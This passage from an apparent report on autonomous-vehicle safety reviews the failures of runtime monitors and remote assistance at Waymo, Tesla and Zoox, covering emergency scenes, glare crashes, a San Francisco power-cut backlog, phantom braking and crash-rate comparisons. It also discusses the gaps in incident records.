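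Emergency scenes have caused similar trouble. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that their cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't mention fire hoses, which appear in Adejumo and colleagues' test scenarios. *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) reported that the letter was aimed mainly at Waymo.

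NHTSA described the problem as a "functional insufficiency", a term that ISO 21448 also uses, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) needs a human driver to watch the road, so a warning is useful only if the driver has time to take over. When Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

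NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD's monitor for such conditions missed them or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In several crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Rabiee and Biswas argue that a monitor's task is easier than that of the vision system it watches. Glare and dust should be ideal cases for this argument, so crashes in those conditions count somewhat against it. But NHTSA collected only crashes, which don't show how often the monitor warned drivers in time.

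Tesla estimated that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for the figures an outsider would need to judge the monitor:

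- how long the system takes to recognise glare or fog after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver
- how many of its alarms were right, how many were false, and how many conditions it missed
- what threshold sets off an alarm
- why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- what changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of missed hazards

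The last question is about the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so the figures may never become public.

### Could someone have described the condition beforehand?

Each of these conditions fits in a short sentence.

| Risky condition | Did the vehicle recognise it? | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| The lane ahead is under water that may be too deep to cross | Yes, but it only slowed down | Keep cars away when flooding is likely |
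| Heavy smoke is covering the road near a fire | Not before it drove in | Better smoke detection |
| A school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing | Yes, but it drove on too soon | Put staying stopped ahead of not blocking the bus |
| Signs or cones close this freeway lane for roadworks | Sometimes | Better recognition, new priorities and better information on planned closures |
| Glare or dust is hiding the road from the cameras | No, or only just before the crash | Updates to the monitor, with NHTSA still investigating |

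None of these conditions is as odd as a truck carrying traffic lights. An engineer could have listed them all from a driving handbook, and a language model given any of the sentences describing them would probably classify the scene as dangerous.

In the flood and school-bus cases, the cars had already recognised the condition and then took the wrong action, so a scene description would have added little. An alarm helps in such cases only if it triggers a suitable fallback, such as stopping before the water. In smoke or glare, a language model could help only if the sensors gave it an accurate description.

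### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies also use people as a slower second check. When a Waymo car is unsure about a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. The arrangement resembles AESOP's, with a person in place of the larger language model.

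A person can also give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo's school-bus update. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

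The car's uncertainty was justified, and it was already acting safely when it requested help, so in this case the request led to the failure. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that on 25 March another Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were loading.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, examines how seven companies use remote staff. All seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, a claim the January incident calls into question. None would disclose how often its vehicles receive help.

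The companies' letters to the senator do describe how the requests for help work. If nobody answers, Aurora's driverless trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. By that account, most requests are unnecessary. Unnecessary requests cause few problems as long as they are spread out over time.

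#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They sometimes also asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests delayed replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The Cyprus Mail reported that videos showed robotaxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

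An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

On a normal day, one car's requests for help are mostly unrelated to another's, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In the power cut, the same condition caused many cars to request help at once. Detection and false-alarm rates measured one car at a time don't reveal this risk, and neither do response times measured on a normal day. Markey's office compared the companies' average signal delays, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, but waiting for a free agent can add minutes.

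The stuck cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent.

Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation, because their caution had caused the trouble. In the Cyprus Mail article, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the power cut as a warning and said an earthquake would have been a problem. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

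Stopping can be dangerous even when the cause is in the vehicles themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out.

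### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking is a false alarm in which a vehicle brakes suddenly for a hazard that isn't there. It can cause a collision because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox's software contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision, or reacted too cautiously, and braked harder than necessary. Zoox updated the software, and NHTSA closed the investigation after seeing data indicating that the update had resolved the problem.

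Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation that found Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that self-driving cars often stop dangerously for harmless roadside objects.

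Needless braking doesn't seem to have made rear-end collisions more common for Waymo than for human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than into human-driven vehicles. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. The smaller reduction in the first figure is unsurprising, since a car has much less control over the driver behind it.

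### What operators publish about their monitors

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two parts. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to track objects. A vision-language model, the "Driving VLM", interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then further on its own driving data. For example, if a vehicle is burning on a road where the lane itself is clear, the model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

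Both parts feed a network that proposes the car's path, and a separate onboard program checks the path before the car follows it. AESOP's slow model runs only after an alarm, but Waymo's vision-language model contributes directly to driving decisions. To make its models fast enough for a car, Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate larger ones.

Waymo also reviews its driving logs with an AI model called the Critic, which flags poor driving. Engineers then generate better alternatives as training data, and a simulator tests the result. This resembles the log-based methods of Gupta and colleagues but uses far more data. In February 2026, Waymo added a simulator that generates rare and complex scenes, so that its software can practise them before a car encounters them on the road (Waymo, 2026).

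These accounts explain the design but don't give a detection rate, false-alarm rate or lead time for rare scenes. They also don't show whether the vision-language model was running in the cars that drove into floodwater and construction zones months later, so those failures are weak evidence about the model. The flood case shows that detecting a hazard isn't enough if the driving software then keeps driving.

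### Crash rates

Despite these incidents, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in a four-city comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers took a lot of work because robotaxi companies had to report even minor bumps until the rules changed in 2025, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on. They say this method can't continue as fleets grow. They could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless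 mileage.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers, which works out to about 4 per million miles, or 200 crashes over the same distance. The cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin their rate was 4% higher, but they had driven relatively little there.

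The results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than people did in those years. They provide much less evidence about the failures in the recall reports, because the data end in 2024, before all of the Waymo incidents described here, and most of those incidents involved no crash. A car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate.

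Cars that crash less often than human drivers on average can also be more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose 1% of the 50 million miles were at dusk, and human drivers would have had 2 crashes in those miles. If 10 of the Waymo cars' 64 crashes happened at dusk, they would crash five times as often as people at dusk and still have 68% fewer crashes overall. IIHS breaks its results down by city and type of crash. To calculate the risk at dusk or in left turns, researchers would also need the number of miles driven at dusk or left turns made, and US rules don't require companies to report even their total mileage.

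### What incident records leave out

Incident records usually leave out the failures that a monitor prevented, because there is nothing to report when a car turns around in time. Suppose one fleet meets 100 flooded roads and its monitor stops the cars at 99 of them, while another fleet has no monitor and meets one flooded road. Each fleet will have one incident on record.

The records also leave out how often vehicles met the same condition safely. Zoox found only one event like the one in June, but it didn't publish how many times its cars had driven near heavy smoke. One failure in ten encounters would be much more alarming than one in ten thousand. For the power cut, Waymo did publish how many dark signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or how many requests they sent.

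Some failures never reach the records. NHTSA found limitations in Tesla's data and labelling that could have led to under-reporting of crashes. Other failures become public only because someone filmed them, and the facts can still be disputed. In November 2026 a video seemed to show a Waymo driving through police tape in Phoenix. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports Waymo's account that an officer strung the tape while the car was stopped, the tape fell to the ground, and the car then inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop.

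Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own logs. Waymo already searches its logs for poor driving, and a similar search for every flooded lane, stopped school bus or cloud of smoke would show how many of these its cars handled well. Engineers could also replay the logs through a monitor to count false alarms, where it would have stopped a car that went on to drive safely.
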